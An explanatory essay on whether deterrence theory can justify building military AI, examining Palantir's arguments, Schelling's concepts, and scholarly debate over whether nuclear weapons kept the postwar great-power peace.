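# Whether deterrence can justify building AI systems with military uses

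## What is deterrence, and how is it used to argue for military AI?

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect that it would bring them more harm than gain, or that it would achieve too little to be worthwhile. A shopkeeper who prosecutes every thief practises deterrence, and so does a government that mines its border. Most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when American strategists had to work out what purpose nuclear weapons could serve if the aim was never to fire them.

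In the 2020s, people began using deterrence to defend military AI, meaning any AI system that armed forces use, from logistics software to autonomous weapons. Many who build or buy these systems argue that they will prevent war. They point to the long peace, the absence of direct war between the great powers since 1945, apart from contested cases such as Korea. They say that nuclear weapons kept that peace and that AI can keep the peace in the future. Most parts of this argument depend on distinctions that strategists drew in the 1950s and 1960s.

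### Deterring and compelling

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling separated deterrence from what he named compellence. Deterrence keeps an adversary from starting something, while compellence makes him do something or stop what he is already doing. They differ in who has to move first. A driver who parks across a road deters, because the oncoming driver must decide whether to collide. A driver who threatens to ram a parked car to make it move has a harder job, because the threat means little until he is going too fast to stop.

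The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 involved both deterrence and compellence. American warnings against putting missiles on the island were deterrence, and they failed. Once the missiles had arrived, President Kennedy had to get them removed, which was compellence, and he chose a naval blockade that left the next decision to Moscow. Schelling noted that compellence is easier to recognize afterwards when it succeeds. Moscow clearly hadn't been about to withdraw its missiles anyway, but a state that doesn't attack never has to admit that a threat stopped it, and perhaps none did. The Russians need not agree that NATO kept them out of Western Europe, Schelling wrote, "and no one can be sure." This makes it hard to credit deterrence with the long peace, because the absence of an attack could mean either that deterrence worked or that nobody meant to attack.

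Scholars also disagree about how broadly to define deterrence. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, describes three definitions. The narrowest covers only threats of military force. A broader one covers any threat, including sanctions and diplomatic isolation. The broadest also includes steps that make an attack look unnecessary, such as reassurance and inducements. Mazarr and colleagues prefer this broadest definition, which they also call dissuasion, because a credible threat can still fail against a government that sees no way to protect its interests short of war.

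### What a deterrent threat needs

Deterrence discourages an attack by leading the would-be attacker to expect either punishment or failure. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker in return. The standard example is the American threat to answer a Soviet nuclear strike with nuclear weapons. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to achieve its aim, for example by stationing enough troops on an ally's border to rule out a quick land grab. Pure denial is hard to tell from ordinary defence, as Mazarr and colleagues point out, and most real strategies mix it with some punishment.

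Strategists also distinguish general deterrence, the ongoing effort to keep a rival from seriously considering an attack, from immediate deterrence, which aims to stop a particular attack that looks imminent. American troops stationed in South Korea have provided general deterrence for decades. Kennedy practiced immediate deterrence on 22 October 1962, when he announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States. Immediate deterrence is usually harder, because by then the other side has urgent reasons to act and may have moved its forces.

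Deterrence works only if the other side believes the threat. A threat to defend one's own country is easy to believe. Schelling observed that nobody doubts American troops would fight for California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would fight for France. His remedy was for a government to remove its own option of backing down, as a general does by burning the bridge behind his army. The Western garrison in Berlin served that purpose.

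A threat deters only if the other side also believes a promise that it will not be harmed if it refrains. In Schelling's example, a man with a gun says "One more step and I shoot." This deters the person facing him only if that person also believes he will not shoot if they stop. Such a promise is called assurance, and advocates of military strength tend to leave it out. Without it a threat can backfire, because an enemy who expects to be attacked whatever he does has a reason to strike first. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025), a short survey by a political scientist at Columbia University, lists reassurance among the requirements of deterrence, alongside clear communication and credible threats.

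Nuclear deterrence also requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Without it, an enemy could destroy the means of retaliation in its first strike, and the threat to retaliate would be worthless. Missile submarines hidden at sea provide this capability. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib write that during the Cold War, whichever superpower attacked could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike.

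### The condition for restraint

All of this fits into one comparison. Schaub (2009) describes deterrence as a choice in which the adversary weighs the expected value of complying against the expected value of defying. In symbols, a state refrains from attacking when

*S* > *pG* − *qC*

where *S* is the value to it of leaving things as they are, *p* the chance that its attack succeeds, *G* what it would gain, *q* the chance that the threatened response comes and *C* the cost of that response. Denial lowers *p*. Punishment raises *qC*, by making the response either worse or more certain. Assurance raises *S*, because the status quo is worth more to a government that does not expect an attack.

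Some invented numbers show how the terms trade off.

| Situation | *S* | *p* | *G* | *q* | *C* | *pG* − *qC* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of punishment | 30 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.5 | 80 | 20 | Refrains |
| No threat | 30 | 0.6 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 60 | Attacks |
| Denial, no punishment | 30 | 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 20 | Refrains |
| Threat of punishment, but no assurance | 10 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.5 | 80 | 20 | Attacks |
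| No threat, contented state | 70 | 0.6 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 60 | Refrains |
| No threat, little to gain | 30 | 0.6 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 24 | Refrains |

In the last two rows, nobody threatens anything, so *qC* is zero. Peace holds anyway, because the state likes its situation or there is little worth taking. This is close to what the political scientist John Mueller thinks happened among the great powers after 1945. An observer who sees only the last column cannot tell these rows from the first.

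The condition also explains why nuclear weapons seemed a special case. If *C* is the destruction of one's country, say 10,000 on the same scale, then a one per cent chance of retaliation gives a *qC* of 100, which cancels the gain from an attack that is certain to succeed. A threat can therefore be enough even if the other side barely believes it. *C* is far smaller for conventional weapons, so a threat to use them must either have a much higher *q* or be combined with denial.

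The model is crude. A fuller version would subtract the attacker's losses in the fighting itself, which occur even if no further retaliation follows and which a good defence increases. More importantly, every quantity in the model is the would-be attacker's own estimate. Mazarr and colleagues give Japan's decision for war in 1941 as a leading case of a government that went ahead despite powerful evidence of the risks. Finally, *S* can be negative, because the scale's zero is an attack that fails and draws no response, and a government that expects ruin if it waits may rate waiting as worse than that. Denial alone cannot deter such a government, since attacking would look better than waiting even if *p* were zero.

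A defender also cannot change one term without affecting the others. Missiles that raise *qC* in the enemy's calculation may also persuade him that he is the next target, which lowers his *S*. This is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe, so they arm too. Whether a new weapon deters depends on the sum of these effects, and a larger arsenal can weaken deterrence overall.

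### The case that Karp and Palantir make

One of the most prominent advocates of AI as a deterrent is Alexander Karp, chief executive of Palantir Technologies, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces, intelligence agencies and businesses. Karp (2023) made the case in a New York Times essay, *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, named after J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In it, Karp opposed the more than 33,000 people who had by then signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of more advanced AI.

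Karp grants that worries about AI are "not unjustified", that combining weapons with increasingly autonomous software brings risks, and that engineers should build barriers between AI programs and systems such as power grids, defence networks and air traffic control. But he opposes halting the development of military AI. Adversaries will not stop to debate its merits, he writes: "They will proceed." He argues that hesitation will be punished and that a lasting peace often requires a credible threat of war.

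Karp takes his theory from Schelling and quotes two of Schelling's best-known lines, that violence must be anticipated if it is to coerce and that "the power to hurt is bargaining power." Both lines concern coercion in general, including compellence. Karp places them in the years of American escalation in Vietnam, and Schelling classed the punitive bombing of North Vietnam as compellence. Karp also leaves out half of the theory. His essay covers the ability and willingness to hurt an opponent (*qC*) but not assurance, though Schelling held that any coercive threat needs it.

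Karp ends the essay with the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to explore an atomic weapon quickly, and Karp asks for the same swiftness now. The Manhattan Project is an apt precedent for urgency but an odd one for deterrence, because the United States used its bombs against a country that had none. Mutual deterrence came only after the Soviet test of 1949.

Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, expanded the argument into a 2025 book, *The Technological Republic*. According to Review of Democracy's *America's Discontent with Democracy* (2025), they call for a new Manhattan Project that would give America and its allies exclusive control of the most advanced AI weaponry: targeting systems, drone swarms and robots. They intend these weapons, more than nuclear ones, to deter war between great powers.

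In April 2026 Palantir posted *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a 22-point digest of Karp and Zamiska's book, on its corporate X account, where it drew 32 million views within days. It declares that the atomic age of deterrence is ending and that "a new era of deterrence built on A.I. is set to begin." Another point repeats the 2023 line about adversaries almost word for word and adds that the only open question about AI weapons is who will build them and for what purpose. The digest also credits American power with nearly a century without military conflict between great powers, though only eight decades have passed since 1945.

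In March 2026, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that the United States had lost the deterrence it needs to prevent future conflicts and that AI companies ought to work with the Pentagon, according to Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has ‘lost deterrence’* (2026). In November, Karp wrote to shareholders that Palantir's employees were pioneering an "antiwar movement", according to Banner and Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs*. He also made an argument for deterrence by punishment, telling analysts that Palantir's products are "built to avoid war" because an adversary who knows how much pain will follow decides that war is not worth it.

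Palantir earns money if governments accept these arguments. Karp acknowledged in 2023 that the company "has a stake in this debate", though he added that its interests and the country's were fundamentally aligned. The stake has grown since. Edison, in *Palantir Made $2.3 Billion Last Quarter and Calls Itself Antiwar*, compares the antiwar letter with the accounts for the third quarter of 2026, which show revenue of $2.313 billion, including $953 million from the US government. Both figures were up 96 per cent on the year before. In the 2023 essay, Karp also reproached Google's engineers for the protest that led their company to drop a Pentagon contract in 2018. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, identifies the contract as Project Maven, a military AI programme, and reports that Palantir took it on, which Karp did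 not mention. Maven has since supplied data for numerous airstrikes in the war against Iran, according to DW's *Palantir* (2026).

Someone with a stake in an argument can still be right, as Edison says. That stake is a reason to check each step of the argument separately, which is easier when the steps are written down.

### Four premises

Stated in full, for a country deciding whether to build, the argument is this:

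1. Nuclear deterrence kept the peace between the great powers after 1945.
2. Military AI can do the same work.
3. If we hold back, our rivals will not, and we will be exposed.
4. The risks and wrongs of building are smaller than those of not building.

People with no commercial interest in military AI accept the first premise, that nuclear weapons kept the peace. Goldstein and Salib call the avoidance of total war between the superpowers one of the great successes of the twentieth century and say that nuclear deterrence was central to it. But they raise this to ask whether advanced AI will break nuclear deterrence, so accepting the premise does not commit anyone to building military AI. Karp and Zamiska are less exact about what kept the peace. If it was American power in general, the lesson concerns military superiority, and the comparison between AI and the bomb is much weaker.

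The argument depends most on the claim that AI can deter as nuclear weapons do, but its advocates support this claim the least. Nuclear weapons deter because their *C* is enormous. Targeting software and drone swarms have no *C* of that size, so they would have to deter by making defeat more likely or retaliation more certain. Apart from four years of American monopoly, the nuclear record also comes from a world in which both superpowers had the bomb and could destroy each other, whereas Karp and Zamiska want one side to have exclusive control. That side's rival would have no second strike of its own, and its *S* might fall a long way. Lonergan doubts that there can be a single answer about AI and deterrence, because "military AI" covers intelligence analysis, decision support, weapons and cyber operations, and each may affect deterrence differently.

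The premise about rivals contains two claims, that they will proceed whatever we do and that their lead would endanger us. Karp asserts both, and was still doing so in October 2026. NDTV Profit's *Palantir CEO's AI Warning* reported that he asked for tighter control of the domestic use of AI that predicts people's behaviour, while warning that similar limits in war could leave America behind its adversaries. The premise doesn't depend on nuclear weapons having kept the peace. Someone who thinks they did nothing for peace might still fear being the only great power without military AI. That is an argument for keeping up with rivals, but it gives no reason to expect that the result will be peaceful.

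The last premise is a moral comparison, but Karp names dangers on each side without weighing them against each other. He may be right that a halt would be misguided, but a halt is only one alternative to building everything that armed forces might want.

### The modest version

A more modest argument leaves out the claim about nuclear weapons and relies only on the claim that AI makes particular kinds of attack less likely to succeed. This is deterrence by denial, which lowers *p* for those attacks. For example, software could spot an invasion fleet in satellite images days sooner, or find and repair holes in a power company's network before an intruder gets in.

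*Beyond deterrence* (2023), a study published by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, gives several general reasons to favour denial. A state can show its defences in exercises and demonstrations, but it cannot easily show that it is willing to punish an attacker afterwards, so an adversary is less likely to misread defences than threats of punishment. Defences also remain useful if deterrence fails, and a state that cannot count on a powerful ally's protection can build its own. The advantage is less secure in cyber operations, because states have put more into offence than defence there.

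The modest version of the argument is much easier to defend, but it justifies much less. It has to be made separately for each system, and it still needs some form of the moral comparison, since a system that stops an invasion may also kill the wrong people. A navy could use it to justify the satellite software without taking a view on what kept Washington and Moscow from war, but could not use it to justify a new Manhattan Project or exclusive control of anything. The navy would also have to show that the software hinders the enemy's surprise attacks more than it helps the navy launch its own.

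## Did nuclear weapons prevent a third world war?

In *History and America's Atomic Future* (2015), the historian Francis Gavin writes that most responsible people in 1945 expected a third world war. None came. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review essay on newer critiques of the idea that nuclear weapons transformed world politics, notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that conventional war between nuclear-armed states has been extremely rare. Scholars agree on this record but not on what caused it.

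The claim that nuclear weapons kept the peace is a counterfactual, since it means that the great powers would have fought each other again if nobody had built the bomb. Mueller (1988), in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, objected that people who credit the bomb assume this and overlook other reasons for peace. Gavin calls explaining why a war did not happen "a methodological nightmare", because historians still can't agree on what caused even a war that did happen, the First World War.

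### What the bomb adds to the horror of war

John Lewis Gaddis, the historian who named the long peace, wrote in 1986 that the Cold War had produced the century's longest period of stability among the great powers (quoted in International Policy Digest). He knew how much killing went on elsewhere, but by peace he meant that the international system held together, as E-International Relations explains. He thought nuclear weapons helped by making it hard for leaders to sustain the optimism that usually precedes a war. He did not think anyone had planned this system, and Foreign Affairs quotes him as writing that the postwar nations "lucked into" it.

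In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) named bipolarity and nuclear weapons as two forces for peace. With only two superpowers, each knew who its enemy was and depended little on allies who might defect. But the long peace has now outlasted the Soviet Union by 35 years, so bipolarity cannot be the whole explanation. On nuclear weapons, Waltz argued that governments are careless about war when they expect to lose little by it, and asked, "Why fight if you can't win much and might lose everything?" Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in 1854 with little information because they expected to beat Russia easily, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev were very cautious over Cuba.

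But conventional war between great powers was already horrible, so defenders of the bomb have to explain what it added. The fullest answer came from another political scientist, Robert Jervis (1988), who replied to Mueller in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*. Jervis put the destruction of a nuclear war at ten times that of any earlier war. More important, he argued, neither side could escape it, so neither could win. His test of winning is modest, since a country only has to end up better off than if it had made the concessions that would have avoided the war. No country would pass that test after an all-out nuclear war. Britain and France did pass it in 1945, because although they gained nothing from the Second World War, they were far better off than they would have been under Nazi domination.

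Jervis also points to the speed of nuclear war. A conventional war takes years to do enormous damage, and a government can open negotiations when its losses become too great. A nuclear war could destroy both countries in days or hours. Full escalation was certain to destroy them, but nobody could be sure where a crisis would stop. Jervis thought this combination made leaders unwilling to start a confrontation unless the stakes were very high.

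### Mueller's four reasons for peace

Mueller argued that four other things would have kept the superpowers from war.

He began with the memory of the Second World War, which killed about 50 million people, almost all of them by conventional means. He wrote that a jump from the 50th floor is more terrifying than a jump from the 5th, but nobody who finds life even minimally satisfying will try either. Jervis replied that the comparison overlooks how differently the war's participants fared. The war destroyed the regimes that started it, but most Germans and Japanese survived and many later prospered. The Allies were not destroyed. Soviet leaders remembered the war as dreadful, but they had won it, and they may even have thought it worth the losses, given the power and prestige it brought them.

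The memory of the First World War also failed to prevent the Second, which began 21 years later. Mueller answers that nearly everyone in Europe had learned the lesson of the first war and that Hitler was the exception. He may be right, but a restraint that fails whenever one such man takes power is weak. And no leader of a great power today is old enough to remember 1945, so something other than memory must be keeping the peace now.

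Mueller's broader explanation is that developed countries have been giving up war for centuries. The Dutch dropped out of great-power competition in 1713 and the Swedes in 1721. By his count, the 48 richest countries had fought almost no wars with each other since 1945, including pairs such as France and Germany that had spent generations fighting or preparing to fight. Nuclear weapons do little to explain why Spain and Italy stay at peace. The historian Lawrence Freedman, in *Can nuclear deterrence preserve the Long Peace between major powers?* (2015), doubts that such changes in attitude would survive a serious crisis, and he wants fear to reinforce the aversion to war. The Second World War opened with limits on bombing civilians, but within about a year air raids on large cities were becoming common.

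Mueller's next reason is that the only countries able to start a world war after 1945 were content. They were the two biggest winners of the Second World War, and each dominated its own sphere. Jervis agreed that the Soviet Union was basically a satisfied power, but argued that the security dilemma keeps even satisfied powers from being safe from each other. In his view, the bomb eases this problem because nobody can mistake an all-out nuclear war for a route to security. Waltz's argument suggests that the bomb might itself have contributed to the contentment, because a state that can deter attack with missiles has less need of extra territory to feel safe.

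The third reason was Soviet ideology. Communist doctrine expected capitalism to fall through revolution, and Moscow preferred subversion, local uprisings and diplomatic pressure to Hitler's kind of conquest. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders had always considered war to be against their interests. This is good evidence that they were not looking for a world war, but weaker evidence that the bomb was irrelevant, because leaders who avoid risking heavy losses are the kind that a threat of heavy losses can deter. Korea, which Mueller treats as an exception, fits this reading, since Stalin approved the North's invasion in 1950 expecting the Americans to stay out.

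Mueller put most weight on the fear of escalation. The men who started the two world wars thought they could win quickly and avoid a war of attrition. After 1945, he argued, leaders on both sides believed that any clash could grow into an intolerable war, and it mattered little whether that war was nuclear. The Korean War reinforced this belief. A limited Soviet-backed probe brought in American and then Chinese armies, and Moscow never tried another like it.

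Jervis's reply is strongest here, because the belief that a conventional war must be long and ruinous doesn't last on its own. Germany won quickly in 1940, as did Israel in 1967. Without nuclear weapons, general staffs on both sides would have spent decades looking for a way to win without heavy losses, and one of them might eventually have thought it had succeeded. Jervis cites a study of American deterrence by Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who found that governments that challenge a deterrent threat almost always believe they can calculate and control the risks, which is much harder to believe about a nuclear war.

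Mueller also lists wars that nuclear states fought, including Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and the Falklands, as cases where the weaker side did not expect escalation. Later writers have used similar lists as proof that deterrence fails, but Freedman objects to this use. Britain did not try to deter Argentina in 1982 because it did not realize it needed to. Freedman thinks historians should look for wars that did not happen, or stayed small, because someone feared nuclear weapons. He is right, though such wars are much harder to find.

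### Would the Soviet army have taken Western Europe?

A narrower version of the claim, and the most popular, is Winston Churchill's statement in 1950 that nothing but the American atomic bomb protected Europe from an overwhelming attack. Mueller replied that this requires three doubtful assumptions: that Moscow saw Western Europe as a prize worth great risks, that the United States would have disarmed as far as it did after 1945 even without the bomb, and that the Soviet army was strong enough to win quickly. George Kennan, the diplomat who devised the American policy of containment, never believed that the Russians would have launched such an attack, even if they had faced no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union also had a famine in Ukraine in 1946 and 1947.

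Mueller then granted all three assumptions and argued that Stalin would still have held back. A Soviet army on the Atlantic coast, like Japan after Pearl Harbor, would have held large conquests but had no means of stopping American factories. Stalin knew what those factories could do, because the United States had sent the Soviet Union more than 409,000 trucks, nearly 2,000 locomotives and 16 million pairs of boots during the war. The United States still finished the war with over $90 billion in surplus war goods, 50% more than the national government spent in 1946.

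Mueller replaces the huge *C* in the condition for restraint with a smaller *C* and a higher *q*. An American president can mobilize in response to an invasion without inviting the destruction of American cities, so a threat to mobilize is easier to believe than a nuclear one.

Jervis doubted that *q* would have been so high. If the Red Army had already pushed the Americans off the continent, Washington might have preferred to make peace rather than fight the Second World War again. For years most American officials believed that the Soviets could win a conventional war in Europe without heavy losses. If Soviet generals had come to believe this too, the boots and locomotives might not have deterred them.

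Mueller's argument is most persuasive for the late 1940s, when Stalin's memory of American wartime production was fresh and his own country was in ruins. It is weaker for the 1970s, when the Soviet Union had rebuilt and its leaders could hope to win a short war before American industry mobilized. Even so, the popular claim that nuclear weapons prevented a third world war holds only if the Soviet government wanted Western Europe badly enough to fight for it, and there is little evidence that it did.

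### What leaders on both sides were thinking

After the Cold War, researchers could check some of this against declassified records and interviews with Soviet and American officials. In *Deterrence and the Cold War*, the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein (1995) used both to reconstruct the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the superpower confrontation at the end of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. They found that deterrence had both provoked and restrained leaders.

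They explain this by separating the strategy of deterrence from its reality. The strategy was what governments did to frighten each other, such as building more missiles, moving them closer and boasting about them. The reality was that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe for both sides.

The strategy helped to cause the Cuban crisis. Khrushchev had made false claims of nuclear superiority, and Kennedy responded by speeding up the American missile programme. That build-up, along with American missiles in Turkey and talk of American superiority, persuaded Khrushchev that the Soviet Union and Cuba both needed protecting, so he sent missiles to the island. Once the crisis began, the actual forces mattered more than the claims about them. Khrushchev removed his missiles, while Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw the ones in Turkey. The United States had about 3,500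 warheads that it could use in a strike, and the CIA thought the Soviets could attack with 350 at most. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled an estimate that perhaps 30 Soviet warheads might get through in retaliation, and said no president would have accepted that.

In 1973 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev hinted that he might send troops to Egypt, and Washington put its forces on alert worldwide to stop him. According to the Soviet officials whom Lebow and Stein interviewed, he had no intention of sending any. The alert therefore prevented nothing, and it left Soviet leaders angry and baffled. But fear of war with the United States had already helped to keep Brezhnev from sending troops.

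Lebow and Stein also compared the nuclear balance from 1947 to 1985 with the seriousness of Soviet challenges, which a panel of scholars and former officials ranked. The challenges peaked around 1948 to 1952 and 1959 to 1962, when American superiority was greatest, with a smaller peak under rough parity from 1979 to 1982. This is evidence against the belief that a bigger American lead made Moscow behave better. But a few peaks cannot prove that superiority provoked the challenges, since Berlin and the rest of central Europe were also less settled in the early years. Lebow and Stein conclude that the superpowers "overdosed" on deterrence, and that a small arsenal and a shared fear of war would have been enough.

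Their evidence is less decisive on the argument between Mueller and Jervis. They agree with Mueller that neither superpower was ever dissatisfied enough to want a war. In the late 1950s and early 1960s the United States might have destroyed the Soviet Union with relatively little damage to itself, but they found no sign that its leaders considered doing so. They also agree with Jervis that fear pulled leaders back from the brink of war, but they could not establish that it was fear of *nuclear* war. McNamara testified that Kennedy worried mainly about a conventional war with the Soviet Union. Other advisers disagreed, saying that the threat of nuclear war was at the back of their minds and probably Kennedy's too. Nothing in the Soviet records or testimony showed which kind of war Khrushchev thought more likely.

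It is also hard to credit the bomb with ending these crises, because it may have helped cause them. Gavin points out that the Cuban missile crisis makes no sense without nuclear weapons, and that the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961 may have begun with Soviet anger at American plans to arm West German forces with them. Without the bomb to restrain them, the superpowers might still have avoided the most dangerous moments of the Cold War.

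### How much credit the bomb can have

Mueller calls the postwar peace "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. He thinks nuclear weapons helped keep the peace and could have done so alone, but that other causes would have kept it without them. He allows that the weapons may have been useful as "extra insurance" against another Hitler or some monumental crisis in central Europe. Evidence that a leader feared nuclear war does not refute him, because he can reply that the same leader would have feared a conventional war enough to avoid it.

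Let *x* be the chance of a great-power war since 1945 in a world without nuclear weapons but otherwise as similar as possible to ours, and let *y* be the chance in the world with them. Nuclear weapons reduced the chance of war by *x* − *y*, which cannot be more than *x* because *y* cannot be less than zero. If *x* was 5 per cent, even a perfect deterrent lowered the chance of war by only 5 percentage points, and in 95 out of 100 such histories there would have been no war to prevent. If *x* was 60 per cent, nuclear weapons may have been the most valuable weapons ever built.

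The severity of a war also matters, not only its likelihood, and a war with nuclear weapons would be worse. The table uses invented probabilities. It assumes that a conventional third world war would have killed 50 million people, like the second, and that a nuclear one would kill ten times as many.

| *x* (no bomb) | *y* (bomb) | Credit, *x* − *y* | Expected deaths, no bomb | Expected deaths, bomb |
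|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 58 points | 30 million | 10 million |
| 5% | 2% | 3 points | 2.5 million | 10 million |
| 5% | 8% | −3 points | 2.5 million | 40 million |

In the middle row, nuclear weapons make war less likely but still raise the expected number of deaths. The last row covers the possibility, raised by Gavin's examples, that nuclear weapons created more danger than they removed. If some wars between nuclear powers would have stayed conventional, the deaths in the final column are too high, but the comparison between the first two rows would still depend heavily on *x*.

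Nobody has observed *x*, because the only history we have since 1945 includes nuclear weapons. Eight decades without a third world war are some evidence about *y*, though near misses complicate even that, but they are no direct evidence about *x*, so estimates of it have to come from elsewhere. People who think *x* is high usually point to the three decades before Hiroshima, when the great powers fought two enormous wars, while people who think it is low cite Mueller's reasons why 1945 was different. Statistical studies of nuclear pairs try to make up for the lack of direct evidence by comparing many states, but they have difficulties of their own.

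Benoît Pelopidas, in a chapter of Shultz and Goodby's *The War That Must Never Be Fought* (2015), notes that since at least 1860 people have expected some terrible new weapon to end war. They were wrong about dynamite, submarines, the machine gun and poison gas. Nuclear weapons could be the exception, for Jervis's reasons, because they make it impossible for either side to win, which the machine gun never did. But that argument depends on particular properties of nuclear weapons, and a new weapon does not acquire them by being frightening or advanced.

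Most scholars who have studied the question closely still think nuclear weapons helped prevent a third world war. Gavin suspects that they made "an enormous, revolutionary difference" but adds that he can't prove it. That assessment seems about right. Jervis shows convincingly how nuclear weapons could restrain leaders who might otherwise have risked war in the hope of a quick victory, but nobody knows how often such leaders would have come along.

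### Which world without the bomb?

So far the comparison has been with a world in which nobody ever gets the bomb. People often shift from that to two other comparisons that need different evidence, one with a world in which only one side lacks the bomb and one with a world in which both sides have it and later give it up.

Mueller and Jervis argue about the *nobody gets it* comparison, between the actual world and one in which no country had nuclear weapons. This comparison suits a historian explaining the Cold War, but no government could have chosen a world without nuclear weapons on its own, even in 1945.

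The *both give it up* comparison matters for disarmament. Waltz wrote that abolishing nuclear weapons would "make the world safe for the fighting of World War III". Pelopidas answers that the nuclear peace is a hypothesis no better established than its rivals, so nobody can be certain that abolishing the weapons would end the peace. A disarmed world would differ from the world before 1945. States would still know how to build the bomb, and the fear of a race to rebuild it might restrain them or might tempt one of them to cheat. They would also almost certainly have had to settle some of their disputes before agreeing to disarm.

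A state deciding whether to build needs the *one side goes without* comparison, because it can refuse to build but cannot make that choice for its rival. The scientists who feared a German atomic bomb faced this comparison, and so does anyone who accepts Karp's premise that adversaries will proceed. A company controls even less, because its own government may hire another supplier.

The answer can differ sharply depending on whether one country or the whole world goes without nuclear weapons. In *Beyond Deterrence*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that shares its title with the Hague study, Gavin imagines the United States scrapping all its strategic nuclear forces while everyone else keeps theirs. He doubts that this would make an invasion of the American homeland more likely, and thinks the same was true fifty years earlier. Yet in the same essay he finds it hard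 to imagine that nuclear deterrence did not play the central part in the decline of great-power war. The two views are compatible because only the second concerns a world without the bomb. His example offers little reassurance to most other countries, since the United States has oceans on two sides and weak neighbours, and many of the allies it protects have neither.

The long peace is least informative about what would happen if only one side had the bomb, because both superpowers had it from 1949 onwards. Mueller and Jervis can each explain that period, but their explanations have opposite implications for a monopoly. If contentment kept the peace, as Mueller argues, a contented rival with a monopoly would have little reason to attack. His example was the United States and Canada: the Americans could have attacked with little fear of military retaliation, but there was no danger that they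 would. If the peace depended on neither side being able to win, as Jervis argues, a monopoly would remove what kept it.

Only the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 comes close to a test. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union or try to drive it out of Eastern Europe, which slightly supports Mueller's view. But Soviet troops could have struck back at Western Europe, which was one reason General Omar Bradley and others opposed some Americans' calls for a preventive atomic war around 1950. The United States was also fairly content with the world as it stood, and a more ambitious government might have used the monopoly differently. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb throughout those four years, so the period does not show what would have happened to a great power that chose to stay without one.

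## What do studies of wars and crises show?

Political scientists have tried to measure the effect of nuclear weapons by comparing many pairs of states, some with the bomb and some without, to see which pairs fight. The published results conflict, and much of the disagreement comes from seemingly minor choices, such as which pairs to include and how many deaths count as a war.

### Pairs of states, year by year

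These studies usually analyse pair-years, meaning two states in one year, such as India and Pakistan in 1987. For each pair-year, they record whether the two states fought and whether both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. *No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) covers 167 countries from 1954 to 2010. In 99.5 per cent of its 566,221 pair-years, neither state threatened or used force against the other.

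Raw averages from such data mislead. Bailo and Goldsmith score each pair of countries in each year on a scale that combines the level of force with the number of deaths. The average is 0.01 for pairs without nuclear weapons, 0.04 for pairs in which one state has them, and 0.25 for nuclear pairs, in which both do. The pairs also differ in other ways, so the 25-fold gap doesn't measure the effect of nuclear weapons. Most pairs without them resemble Tanzania and Turkey, which have little to fight about and no easy way to reach each other. Countries also build nuclear weapons partly because they have dangerous enemies, so the hostility often came before the weapons.

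Researchers therefore control for other things that affect the chance of war, including distance, alliances, wealth and earlier conflict. Neighbours have borders to dispute and can invade each other by land. Allies such as Britain and France would be at peace with or without their warheads. Rich countries have more to lose from a war and can more easily afford a bomb, so researchers who left out wealth might attribute to the bomb a peace that came from prosperity. Old enemies are also more likely to fight than states that never had a quarrel.

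A typical model looks like this:

log-odds of war = *a* + *b* × (both nuclear) + *c* × (distance) + *d* × (alliance) + …

A computer finds the coefficients that best fit the record, including *b*, the one for nuclear weapons. Other things being equal, a nuclear pair's odds of war are *e*^*b* times those of a pair without nuclear weapons. If *b* is zero, the bomb makes no difference to the odds, and if *b* is −0.7, the bomb roughly halves them.

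### A factor of 2.7 million

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war drop sharply when both states have nuclear weapons. When only one has them, disputes and wars both become more likely. The study also found that pairs of nuclear states take more risks in smaller disputes. Theorists call this the stability-instability paradox. If each side is confident that the other will avoid a nuclear war, a small fight looks safer.

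In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Bell and Miller reran this analysis with Rauchhaus's own data and code. The earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars, and Bell and Miller attributed the size of that figure to a computational error.

The estimate that nuclear pairs are 2.7 million times less likely to go to war should have looked wrong from the start. If ordinary pairs go to war once in 5,000 pair-years, the estimate implies that nuclear pairs would do so once in 13.5 billion pair-years. Bailo and Goldsmith's data contain 44 nuclear pairs, so the world could expect one such war about every 300 million years. Those pairs have 1,115 pair-years of history between them, which is too short a record to measure a risk that small.

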